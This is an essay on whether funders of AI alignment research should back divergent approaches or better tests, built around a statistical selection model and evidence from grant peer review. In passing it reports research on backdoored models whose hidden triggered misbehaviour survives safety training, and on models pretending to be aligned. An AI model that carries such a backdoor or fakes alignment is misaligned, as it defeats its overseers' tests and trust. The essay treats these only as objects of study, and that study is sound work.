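# Funding a wider spread of AI alignment approaches versus measuring existing ones more precisely

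## The choice between new approaches and better measurement

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Governments, charities and AI companies fund it, and they can spend the money on new approaches unlike those they already support or on better tests of existing ones. Either can lead to a better method, but money spent on one is not available for the other.

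Suppose a funder has one grant left and two applications. One comes from a small team that wants to build an AI system out of many separately trained parts, each with narrow abilities, so that some parts can check others. Few people have tried this, and the team expects it will probably fail. The other applicants want to plant hidden faults in AI models, apply the standard alignment methods, and count how often each method removes the fault and how often it only hides it. If the modular system works, the field may gain a better method than any it has now. The test would not produce a new method, but it could show that one in everyday use does not work.

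An alignment approach here means a distinct line of work on making AI systems behave as people intend. The modular system is a divergent bet, meaning an approach that rests on different assumptions from most funded work and usually has a low chance of a large benefit.

### Families of alignment approach

*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes alignment research as work on getting AI to follow human intent without harmful side effects and on keeping people in control of it. Most of this work falls into a few families of approaches, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes several of them.

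Training methods reward a model for good behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the original model is then trained to produce outputs that score well. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. In AI debate, for instance, two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. Interpretability researchers study the activity inside a network and sometimes alter it, such as by finding a pattern associated with honesty and strengthening it. Safety by design means building a different kind of system from the start. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed Scientist AI, which would explain observations and answer questions but pursue no goals. In mathematical theory,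 researchers prove what a scheme can guarantee, for example that honest strategies succeed in certain idealised forms of debate.

The families of approaches overlap, and some methods combine easily. For example, interpretability tools work on models already trained with RLHF. Scientist AI, however, would need its own training procedure from scratch.

### Two meanings of evaluation

Researchers use "evaluation" for two activities. One is proposal review, which means judging research before anyone funds it. The AI Security Institute did this for the Alignment Project, the grant programme it launched in July 2025. The programme received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. Staff assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then read the full proposals, and 60 projects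 received funding.

Method evaluation means testing a developed alignment method on AI models, with benchmarks or audits. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues of models with a backdoor, a hidden tendency to misbehave only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. They applied RLHF, fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless outputs, and adversarial training, which exposes a model to inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Even together, these methods could leave the backdoor in place. The test in the funder's pile is a similar experiment.

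Reviewers of a proposal have to predict how work that nobody has done yet will turn out, whereas researchers evaluating an existing method can repeat the evaluation on more models or with more test cases. A panel that rejects a good proposal seldom learns what it lost, while a bad method that passes a test may be put into use partly because of that result.

Most studies of research funding concern proposal review. They come from metascience, the empirical study of how research is done and funded. UKRI's *Metascience research grants*, a call for proposals from Britain's largest public research funder, adds to this definition the aim of improving how institutions do and fund research. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* includes a typical result. In one trial, applicants reviewed each other's proposals, and the consistency of their scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from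 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. The unit also ran trials of another change to proposal review, in which chance decides among fundable applications near the budget cut-off.

Anyone who runs a grant panel can use the figure on reviewers. It does not show that high-scoring projects turned out well, since nine reviewers can agree and all be wrong. It also has little bearing on whether a benchmark can distinguish a working alignment method from a broken one. A finding about how much extra reviewers add would therefore not be an argument for or against the funder's second application.

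### Why alignment lacks the usual outcome measures

To judge a way of funding research, metascientists need to measure what the money produced, and they commonly use citations. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) points out that an author may cite a paper to criticise it or as trivial background. When groups of academics define research quality, they tend to leave out citations and choose rigour, originality and significance. None of these measures would show whether an alignment method works, because a careful, original and highly cited paper can describe a technique that fails on the next generation of models.

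*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why researchers cannot measure alignment directly. To make a model more capable, engineers train it, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. To test alignment the same way, they would need to see whether a deployed system takes misaligned actions, but nobody can safely give an advanced system the chance to cause serious harm. Researchers therefore use proxies, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker and safer models, and judge how far the results carry over. The paper counts that judgement among the tasks on which people err systematically. Science has often recovered from such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment and special relativity led physicists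 to abandon the idea. In alignment, the correction may come too late, because developers could deploy a misaligned system before anyone notices the mistake.

The systems that worry researchers most do not exist yet. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, said that the field was still working "on easy mode" because its models were not really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. How much researchers can learn about future models from a good score on today's depends on how similar the two turn out to be.

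*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes the broader argument that precise measurement of alignment is impossible. A benchmark would require someone to write down the true objective the system should pursue, but developers train systems on proxies precisely because they can rarely do that. This is a good reason to distrust any single number for how aligned a system is. But one test could still be better than another, and the funder's applicants promise only a better test.

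### The case for new approaches

The case for new approaches is that current methods may share a flaw. If they do, more precise measurement may expose the flaw but will not produce a method without it.

Dung and Mai looked for such flaws by checking seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes, which they define as conditions with a non-negligible chance that the technique fails to provide safety. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models: RLHF, a variant in which an AI supplies the feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger system. By Dung and Mai's reckoning, all three fail under the same five conditions:

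- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Systems learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, spreads bad behaviour to other areas.
- Judging an answer turns out to be hardly easier than producing one.
- Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

When developers stack several techniques as layers of protection, the benefit depends on how much the techniques' failures overlap. In Dung and Mai's example, ten techniques that each fail one time in ten, independently, all fail together one time in ten billion. If their failures coincide perfectly, they all fail together one time in ten, so the nine extra layers add nothing. Dung and Mai conclude that research money should often go to techniques with unusual weaknesses, even ahead of techniques that fail less often.

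The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. Some of its conclusions are shaky. For example, their table lists iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into pieces for weaker AIs, as not prone to deception or collusion between systems, but their text says it may be prone to both. Their results also suggest a risk in funding divergent approaches. The two techniques with the fewest failure modes, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, are costly or likely to yield less capable systems, so companies in a race may decline to use them even if they work.

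OpenAI, which puts much of its own alignment effort into methods that scale with its models, has publicly made a version of the argument for funding a wider spread of approaches. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it said it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project because the field needs research that would matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale". It wanted some of that work to be "uncorrelated".

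The argument goes back at least to Krakovna (2017), whose *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* started from the fact that nobody knew what advanced AI would look like. Some researchers assumed that it would resemble the systems of the time and ran experiments on those, while others worked from first principles without that assumption. Researchers also disagreed about whether to specify human values explicitly or have systems learn them from data, and whether safe AI would be one unified system or a collection of modules. Krakovna wrote that teams working from different assumptions would waste some effort, but that the variety made it more likely that "at least some of us will be right". One of the assumptions she thought relatively neglected was modular design, the idea behind the first application in the funder's pile.

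Krakovna judged a line of research by whether it helped cover the space of reasonable assumptions. She gave the example of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose work was controversial but rested on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. By this standard, a project can be worth funding because it differs from the others, even if it is unlikely to succeed. But someone has to decide which assumptions are reasonable. Krakovna raised the idea of a lottery among proposals, but only after a filter for quality, so whoever runs the filter would still have to make that decision.

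Funding more varied approaches also has limits. The forum post *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* argues that all approaches run into the same problem. If that is right, a new approach helps only if it addresses that problem. The case for a wider spread depends on the problem being common among the methods funders now support and absent from at least some they have passed over.

### The case for better measurement

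Krakovna's essay does not discuss how anyone would find out which team had been right. The case for measurement starts with that question, because a good idea is of little use if nobody can tell that it works.

Tests can change what researchers work on. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* includes a report by Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a network's activity into recognisable concepts. The team got negative results on practical tasks and gave research on the tool a lower priority. The tests produced no new method, but they freed people to work on something else. For unlearning, the removal of selected knowledge or abilities from a model, tests lag behind the methods. Arb Research lists eighteen outputs on unlearning and a critique whose title calls existing evaluations inconclusive, so another method would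 be hard to rank against the others.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the complaint to AI evaluation as a whole, where practices differ so much that researchers cannot compare their results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats what counts as evidence in alignment as unsettled and proposes remedies such as preregistration, in which researchers commit to a plan before they see the data.

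A false pass, where a method passes its tests but does not work, is worse than an inconclusive result because developers may rely on the method. Gordon Worley (2018) argues in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* that most outcomes lie close to total success or existential catastrophe, so the field should rather ignore a research programme that would have succeeded than pursue one that unexpectedly fails. This seems right about deploying a method but much less convincing about funding one. If a programme fails openly, the loss is its grant and some years of work. A catastrophe would require people to believe that the programme had succeeded, and better tests make that mistake less likely without requiring funders to reject the programme at the start.

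Funding measurement could narrow the field, even if the people who build the tests don't intend it to. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* cites Dotan and Milli's point that benchmarks shape what counts as progress, and therefore which research directions gain legitimacy. There may be no sensible way to score a modular system or a theorem on a benchmark built around chatbots trained with RLHF.

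The test looks attractive to a funder if the field has many dissimilar approaches and no good way to compare them, while the modular system looks attractive if the field has sound tests but nearly identical methods. The gain from either grant, measured by the value of the best approach the field chooses, depends on how widely approaches differ in true value and how closely their scores follow that value.

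## How spread and measurement each raise the value of the best approach

Suppose developers test ten alignment approaches and adopt only the one with the highest score. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, studied a similar problem, in which groups generate ideas and pick the best. They named four things that determine how good the picked ideas are: the average quality of all the ideas, their number, how much they vary in quality, and how well the group can tell good ones from bad. A simple statistical model combines the four.

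### The selection model

Each approach has a true value, which is how well it would make AI systems behave as intended. The true values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ, called the spread. A test gives each approach a score equal to its true value plus an error. The errors are independent of the true values and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, called the measurement error.

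A high score is partly merit and partly luck. The share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences is

ρ² = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

The square root of this share, ρ, is the test's accuracy, meaning the correlation between score and true value. If an approach scores some distance above average, its expected true value is only ρ² times that distance above average. *How much do you believe your results?* (Neyman 2023) gives an example with trials of health treatments. When σ and τ are both 1, a treatment that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. When τ is 3, ρ² falls to 0.1, and even a treatment that scores 10 has an expected true value of just 1.

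The remaining step is to find how high the top score will be. Let e(n) be the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores have a standard deviation of √(σ² + τ²), so the top score is expected to lie e(n) × √(σ² + τ²) above the average. Multiplying by ρ² takes out the luck. What remains is the selection gain, G, which is how far the chosen approach exceeds the average one in true value, in expectation:

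G = e(n) × √(σ² + τ²) × ρ² = e(n) × ρ × σ

*Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives e(n) exactly as the integral n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx over all x, where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x. This equals 1.54 for ten approaches, 1.87 for twenty and only about 2.5 for a hundred.

Plant breeders use a formula of the same form, called the breeder's equation. *Enhancing the rate of genetic gain in public-sector plant breeding programs* (Cobb, Juma and colleagues, 2019) gives the improvement per year as the genetic variation in the population, times the intensity of selection, times the accuracy of selection, divided by the years each breeding cycle takes. Intensity corresponds to e(n), because a breeder who chooses from more plants can be stricter.

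The table shows G for ten approaches with a spread of 1, and how G changes when one quantity changes. The measurement error starts equal to the spread in the middle column and three times as large as the spread in the right-hand column.

| Change | G, starting from τ = 1 | G, starting from τ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (n = 10, σ = 1) | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| Double the number of approaches to 20 | 1.32 | 0.59 |
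| Halve the measurement error | 1.38 | 0.85 |
| Raise the spread by half | 1.92 | 1.03 |
| Remove the measurement error entirely | 1.54 | 1.54 |

Raising the spread by half increases the gain more than even perfect measurement does when τ = 1, but less when τ = 3, where perfect measurement triples the gain.

More approaches of the same kind add little when tests are poor. Doubling their number raises G by 21% in both columns, but when τ = 3 that increase is only 0.10. Matching the gain from halving the error would take a total of about 24 approaches in the middle column and about 170 in the right-hand column.

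This is one reason to distinguish a larger number of approaches from a wider spread. Ten more variants of RLHF would raise n but leave σ about the same. A divergent approach such as the modular system may raise σ, which enters the formula both directly and through accuracy. The same test ranks approaches more reliably when they differ more.

### Percentage effects

The gain is G = e(n) × σ² / √(σ² + τ²), which gives the effect of small changes in σ and τ. If the spread σ rises by 1%, the numerator rises by 2%. The denominator rises by only ρ² per cent, because σ² is a share ρ² of the total under the root, so G rises by (2 − ρ²) per cent. If τ falls by 1%, the numerator stays the same and the denominator falls by (1 − ρ²) per cent, so G rises by the same percentage.

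When ρ² is 0.5, 1% more spread adds 1.5% to the gain and 1% less error adds 0.5%. When ρ² is 0.1, they add 1.9% and 0.9%. The difference is always one percentage point. If spread (σ) and error (τ) both grew by 1%, accuracy would stay the same and the gain would rise by 1%, so the increase from extra spread must exceed the loss from extra error by that amount.

This comparison uses equal percentage changes and leaves out what they cost. A 1% cut in error might cost far less than a 1% increase in spread, so spread is not necessarily the better purchase. The ratio between the two effects also falls from 3 to 1 when ρ² is 0.5 to about 2 to 1 when ρ² is 0.1, so cutting error compares most favourably with increasing spread when measurements are least precise.

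Better measurement, however, can raise G only until the error is gone, at which point G equals e(n) × σ. Starting from ρ² = 0.5, it can raise G by at most 41%, and from ρ² = 0.1, by at most 216%. The formula sets no such limit on spread, although in practice somebody has to think of the new approaches.

The formula also measures the gain over the average approach, and widening the spread may lower that average. In the table, raising σ from 1 to 1.5 added 0.83 to G. If a funder replaced all ten approaches with more varied ones whose average value was more than 0.83 lower, the chosen approach would be worse than before.

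Plant breeders face this problem when they cross their best lines with wild or foreign plants. Cobb and colleagues warn that constantly bringing in such material, which has low breeding value, slows yearly progress. They cite programmes that instead bred within a closed population of good plants, including a Brazilian one that raised upland rice yields by 3.6% a year over three cycles. *Biocultural diversity and crop improvement* is more favourable to variety. It describes how breeders have drawn on ever wider kinds of diversity over the past century, with the help of new selection tools.

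The warning applies less strongly to alignment. When a breeder crosses in a poor plant, the offspring inherit its genes. Funding a poor alignment approach wastes the grant, but developers can still use the best of the others, as long as tests show that the new one is poor.

### Approaches that are harder to measure

The main exception is when τ grows along with σ. The argument so far assumes that τ stays the same, but unfamiliar approaches may be harder to test than familiar ones. For example, the modular system would be harder to test on a benchmark built for chatbots.

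Suppose the error grows in proportion to σ raised to some power k. A 1% increase in spread then brings a k% increase in error, and G changes by (2 − ρ²) − k(1 − ρ²) per cent. More spread lowers the gain once k exceeds

(2 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²)

This threshold is 3 when ρ² is 0.5, so the error would have to grow three times as fast as the spread, in percentage terms, for extra variety to do harm. When ρ² is 0.1, the threshold is only 2.1, so a field with bad tests has less room to add approaches that are even harder to test. For a large change, such as raising the spread by half when σ = τ = 1, the gain falls below its old level only if the error nearly triples, to more than 2.8.

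There is some reason to expect k to be above zero. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) expect more complicated AI-written alignment plans to have larger effects on the world, which widens the range of true values, and to be harder for people to evaluate. But they note that some very good plans might be easier to check, such as those that come with a formal proof. An approach from mathematical theory could therefore be both unusual and fairly easy to evaluate, at least as far as the proof goes. They discuss judging plans in advance, but the same could well be true of testing finished methods.

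A real field would have both familiar approaches with small errors and unfamiliar ones with large errors. Neyman's essay has a similar example, with 2,000 health treatments whose true values have a spread of 1. Trials of half the treatments have an error of 1, and trials of the other half have an error of 3. Nearly all the highest scores come from the badly measured half, because luck varies more there. Someone who picks by raw score will choose those treatments and find that they are worse than their scores suggested.

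Someone who first discounts each score for luck will do the opposite. After discounting, the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.71 for the well-measured treatments and 0.32 for the badly measured ones, which is ρσ in each case. The ten best estimates will almost certainly all come from the well-measured half. Neyman finds that even if the badly measured treatments are better on average by a full standard deviation, the best estimate is still very likely to belong to a well-measured treatment.

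For a funder, an approach unlike the existing ones and a test for it can therefore be worth much more together than separately. If nobody can measure how well the modular system works, careful developers will rarely choose it even when it is the best option, and careless developers may choose it for the wrong reason.

### Heavy tails

Under a normal distribution, extreme values are so rare that the best of a hundred approaches is not much better than the best of ten. Some quantities instead have a Pareto tail, where the chance that a value exceeds x is proportional to x to the power −α. A smaller α means a heavier tail, with more frequent extremes. The best of n draws is roughly the value that one draw in n exceeds, so it grows roughly as n to the power 1/α. With α = 2.5, each doubling of the number of approaches raises the value of the best by about 32%, however many there already are.

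de Treville, Petty and Wager (2014), in *Economies of Extremes*, compared the two kinds of distribution, giving both an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The best of 25 draws was 1.39 on average with the normal distribution and 1.58 with the heavy-tailed one. For 3,200 draws the figures were 1.71 and 4.65. The standard deviation, which is how σ measures spread, was the same throughout. So σ alone can hide most of what matters about a set of long shots.

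Their practical example was a venture-capital firm that evaluated about 700 deals over 11 years, invested in 35, and turned away another 66 interesting ones for lack of time. They estimated a tail equivalent to α = 2.5 from the proceeds of 2,037 stock-market flotations. With that tail, evaluating the extra 66 deals would have raised the portfolio's value by about 3.7%. The figure was still 3.5% when they added moderate errors of judgement to a simulation. The firm judged investments before making them, which is more like reviewing proposals than testing alignment methods. But the arithmetic of extremes is the same for both, as long as the errors have lighter tails than the true values.

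If that condition holds, measurement matters less than the normal model suggests. A reader's comment on *How much do you believe your results?* objects to Neyman's examples on these grounds. When the best option is ten standard deviations above the average, a normally distributed error of ordinary size will hardly hide it. Returns to industrial research are often heavy-tailed. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) cites data in which the most profitable tenth of innovations brought in 48% to 93% of all profits, depending on the sample. Nobody has comparable figures for alignment approaches, and Thomas and Kwa say they do not know whether the value of alignment plans has a heavy tail.

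The situation reverses if the errors have the heavier tail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined what happens when someone accepts only options that score above a threshold and keeps raising it, assuming that errors are independent of true values. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. If the errors have a heavy tail and the true values have a sufficiently lighter one, the expected value of an accepted option falls back towards the average of all options as the threshold rises, so in the limit selection gains nothing. If the errors instead have a tail that shrinks faster than any exponential, as normally distributed errors do, and true value has no upper bound, the expected value of an accepted option grows without limit.

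The difference comes from the most likely way to reach a very high score. With normal errors, a fairly large error combined with fairly high merit is more probable than an extreme value of either one, so a top score usually reflects both luck and real merit. With heavy-tailed errors, the most likely explanation is a single enormous error, which can give a top score even to an approach with no merit.

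False passes can have the same effect. Suppose a test is exact for most approaches, but each approach has a 2% chance of getting an enormous score whatever its true value. With a spread of 1, the gain is about 1.26 for ten approaches and 1.25 for twenty. For a hundred it falls to 0.33, because at least one approach will probably get a false pass and win. In this example, funding more approaches makes the final choice worse, and a funder would do more good by halving the rate of false passes than by doubling the number of approaches.

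Rare errors do less damage in a field of ten approaches, which is far too small to reach the limit where selection gains nothing. They do more damage when automated systems generate and score thousands of variants.

Heavy-tailed errors are common in science. Bailey (2016) analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. Disagreements of five standard deviations were up to 100,000 times more frequent than the stated uncertainties implied. The differences often approximately followed a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean.

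Uncertainty about the error has a similar effect. In one version of Neyman's example, nobody knows how noisy each trial was, only that most have an error between 1 and 3 and a few have more. The expected true value is then highest at a score of about 2.8. It falls as scores rise above that, because higher scores are more likely to come from a very noisy trial.

The evidence from AI is more reassuring but narrow. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two RLHF reward models gave to thousands of random or machine-written texts, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. But these scores were for single outputs, and errors in comparing whole alignment methods could be different.

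Light tails also give little protection if errors depend on true values. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where true values are normal and errors are normal with an average of zero, but only mediocre options have any error. The best options therefore get accurate scores, while some mediocre ones get much higher scores by luck. As the threshold rises, the expected value of an accepted option again returns to the average. They suspect that some dependence of this general kind explains why, in earlier experiments, training harder on a reward model eventually made the results worse. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* doubted that independence is ever a sensible assumption for alignment, since a judge's rating of a proposal containing superhumanly clever manipulation would not be the truth plus random noise.

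### Approaches that fail together

The selection model also treats the approaches as independent of one another, but alignment methods often rest on common assumptions. Suppose five approaches all depend on an assumption that has a 20% chance of being true. If it is true, each approach works with a probability of 50%, separately from the others. If it is false, none of them works. The chance that at least one works is

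0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 19.4%

Adding five more approaches of the same kind raises this to just 20.0%. When the assumption holds, one of the first five will almost certainly work anyway, and when it does not hold, the extra five fail too. Adding instead one long shot that has a 5% chance of working and does not depend on the assumption raises the figure to

1 − (0.806 × 0.95) = 23.4%

The long shot adds 4.0 percentage points to the chance that at least one project works, while another five conventional projects together add 0.6. It adds more even though its own chance of working is only 5%, half that of each of the five similar approaches. Even an independent project with a less than 1% chance of working would add more than the five extra conventional ones.

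The gain in the example depends on the long shot being independent. If the long shot also needed the common assumption to be true, and still had a 5% chance overall, it would add less than 0.2 percentage points. A funder therefore needs to know why a project is unlikely to work. Some projects are unlikely to work because they rely on something most researchers doubt, and others because their teams are less skilled at overcoming the usual obstacles. Dung and Mai compare failure modes to try to find out which techniques would fail for the same reasons.

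Correlation has the same effect in the selection model. Suppose the uncertainty about each of ten approaches has a standard deviation of 1, but half of the variance comes from an assumption that all ten share. That half raises or lowers all ten true values together, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. The spread among the ten is then 0.71, and with τ = 1 the gain falls from 1.09 to 0.63.

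Errors can also be common to all approaches. If a benchmark is too lenient by the same amount for every method, the ranking does not change, so G does not change either. The inflated scores can still lead developers to use the best method even when none is good enough. Alignment researchers need to know which approach is best and whether it is good enough, but the selection model covers only the first question.

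These success probabilities also assume that someone always recognises a working approach when it exists. If tests identified a working approach only 83% of the time, the set with the long shot would lead to a usable method no more often than the original five with perfect tests.

### Parallel research

Economists studied the value of trying several approaches at once long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Nelson (1959) wrote *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, and concluded that parallel projects are most clearly worthwhile when the technical advance is large, nobody is sure which alternative is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the complete system.

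Scherer retells a numerical example from Nelson's 1961 article. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft and can build prototypes for $10 million each, which takes 20 months. Each prototype has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which will need another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design will need another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the programme costs $90 million and takes 58 months on average. A second prototype raises the chance of at least one good design to 64%, which lowers the average to $88 million and 50.8 months, even with the second prototype's cost included. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best.

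In Nelson's example, building a prototype shows for certain which kind of design it is. If the Air Force learned nothing from the prototypes, it would have to choose between the two designs at random. The programme would then cost $100 million and still take 58 months, so the second prototype would waste $10 million. Parallel research is worth funding only if people can tell the results apart in time to act on them.

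Scherer objects that Nelson compared parallel prototypes only with a single one. The Air Force could also build one prototype and start another only if the first disappointed. With up to three attempts in sequence, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million but the programme takes 65.7 months. Parallel work is therefore mainly a way to save time, and Scherer finds that it is worth more when success brings larger benefits or each attempt is less likely to succeed. Both conditions seem to hold for alignment, particularly if capable AI systems arrive before researchers can try one idea after another.

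One of Scherer's cases shows how unreliable early judgements can be. In 1942 the American authorities were supporting five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, each at an expected cost of about $100 million. The apparent ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Separation by centrifuge was among the favourites in December 1941, but by November 1942 it had proved intractable and the authorities had cancelled its production plant. If they had backed only the favourites of 1941, they might have chosen badly.

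Scherer's calculations treat every attempt as independent, but he warns that an organisation that launches many projects may favour certain broad technical approaches, so that its attempts overlap and are worth less. Separate funders can also end up supporting the same obvious ideas without any agreement between them, because, as *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* points out, many of the possible strategies for attacking a scientific problem are public knowledge.

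### Diversity among researchers

In Nelson's example a manager decides how many designs to try, but in most of science researchers decide for themselves what to try and learn from each other's results. Zollman (2007) used computer simulations to study how this affects a community. In models of this type, each scientist works with whichever method currently looks better and sees their own results and those of some colleagues. If the better method happens to do badly in a few early experiments and everyone hears about it, they may all abandon it, and then nobody collects the evidence that would have shown the mistake.

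Zollman found that in some contexts a community is more reliable when its members know less about their colleagues' results. Unlucky results in one place then do not discourage everyone, and somebody keeps working on the unpopular method. But across his simulations, more reliable communities took longer to reach the right answer.

The early results mislead people only because they contain error. If measurements were exact, one experiment would settle which method was better, and there would be no need to withhold results from anyone. So better tests and continued variety are partly substitutes in this setting. The case for supporting a few unpopular lines of alignment research is stronger when early tests are noisy. A funder can support them directly by paying some teams to continue, without hiding any results.

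In 2010 Zollman coined the term "transient diversity" for the pattern a research community should aim for. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* describes this as researchers exploring rival theories in parallel long enough to identify the best one, and then converging on it. The paper also questions whether such diversity is the decisive factor in efficient research.

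*Better than Best* reports a related result from simulations of group problem-solving. Groups whose members each adopted a randomly chosen solution that was better than their own could outperform groups whose members always adopted the best one available. Always adopting the best can lead everyone to the same solution before anyone has developed the alternatives far enough to show their value. Alignment developers who all adopt the method with the top benchmark score run the same risk, even if the benchmark ranks today's methods correctly.

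## How well proposals can be judged before they are funded

The accuracy ρ in the selection model can describe a panel of reviewers as well as a test of finished methods. For a panel, the score is its rating of a proposal and the true value is what the project would achieve if funded. Many estimates of this accuracy come from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a public funder of medical research. At the NIH, three reviewers score each application, and a committee then discusses and scores roughly the better half. The NIH converts the committee's average score to a percentile, the percentage of applications that scored as well or better, so a lower percentile is better.

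### Scores and later results

Lauer and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, followed 6,873 cardiovascular research grants that the NIH's heart institute made between 1980 and 2011. They counted the articles from each grant that drew more citations than 90% of articles of the same topic, type and year. Grants with better peer-review percentiles produced somewhat more of these top articles, but they also had larger budgets, and the number of top articles per million dollars had no relation to the percentile.

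The scores were very poor at separating grants that produced a top article from those that did not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful grant had a better score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Lauer and colleagues found an AUC of 0.52. If scores and results both followed normal distributions, that would mean an accuracy of about 0.04.

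Li and Agha (2015) reached a more favourable conclusion from about 130,000 grants that the NIH as a whole had funded between 1980 and 2008. They found that better scores consistently went with more publications and citations (Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* is an annotated version of the study). Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, keeping only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better because the NIH now seldom funds anything with a worse score. Among these grants, the AUC was 0.54 and scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in citations. Of the grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 17% produced no citations.

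Part of the disagreement comes from the range of scores. About a fifth of Li and Agha's grants scored worse than the 20th percentile, and many scored worse than the 40th. Reviewers are much better at telling strong applications from weak ones than at ranking the strong ones. Fang and colleagues accept that scores have some predictive value over the full range.

The two teams also asked different questions. Li and Agha asked whether better scores go with better results on average. They do, even in the narrower sample, where each percentile point worse went with 9.6 fewer citations. A ten-point difference therefore came to 96 citations, when about half the grants had fewer than 128. Fang and colleagues asked whether a score can identify the grants that will do well. It can hardly do so, because grants with the same score had widely different results. Only grants at the 2nd percentile or better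 had significantly more citations than those with worse scores. A funder that makes thousands of grants can still benefit from a small average difference, but scores give almost no help in choosing between two good applications.

Fang and colleagues suspected that even the average difference was partly an artefact. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while the NIH became more selective, so later grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. But they report that the year of the grant did not affect the relation between scores and results in Li and Agha's analysis.

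The correlation in the narrower sample was about 0.09. In the selection model, a funder who picked the highest-scoring of ten such applications would gain 0.14 standard deviations over an average choice, compared with 1.54 for perfect judgement.

Results from other funders vary. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) studied a programme that funded 227 of 2,063 applications and found a moderate correlation between review scores and later citations. Guthrie and colleagues (2018), cited in Haining Wang's *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026), reviewed 105 studies and concluded that grant review predicts performance weakly at best and that its clearest effect is a bias against innovative work.

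### Range restriction

These studies are all limited because researchers can observe results only for funded projects, even though every application gets a score. Funded projects mostly have similar, good scores, so other causes account for most of the differences in their results. This makes the correlation between scores and results lower among funded projects than it would be among all applications, an effect called range restriction.

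*Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) uses a test for choosing trainee pilots to show how a correlation can shrink when only the top scorers are compared. Scores on the test had a correlation of 0.64 with success in pilot school, but only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores. The second figure was lower because nearly everyone the test would have screened out was missing from the comparison.

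The NIH is about as selective. Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH centre that manages most of its reviews, examined 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008. The agency funded 17.4% of them, and 97% of those funded had a percentile of 30 or better. If scores and results are normally distributed, a standard correction for range restriction raises the correlation from 0.09 among the top fifth of applications to about 0.19 among all applications. Other assumptions give higher figures, so reviewers may be considerably more accurate than the raw correlation suggests.

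Selection after the review distorts the comparison further. About 15% of the funded applications in Lindner and Nakamura's data would not have been funded on scores alone. Officials chose these applications because they saw promise in them, and often negotiated changes with the applicants before funding them. The resulting projects were therefore probably better than their original scores indicated, which makes the scores look less accurate than they were. Lindner and Nakamura also reject citations alone as a measure of scientific impact. They conclude that nobody has yet run a proper test of NIH review, which would require funding projects at random across the whole range of scores.

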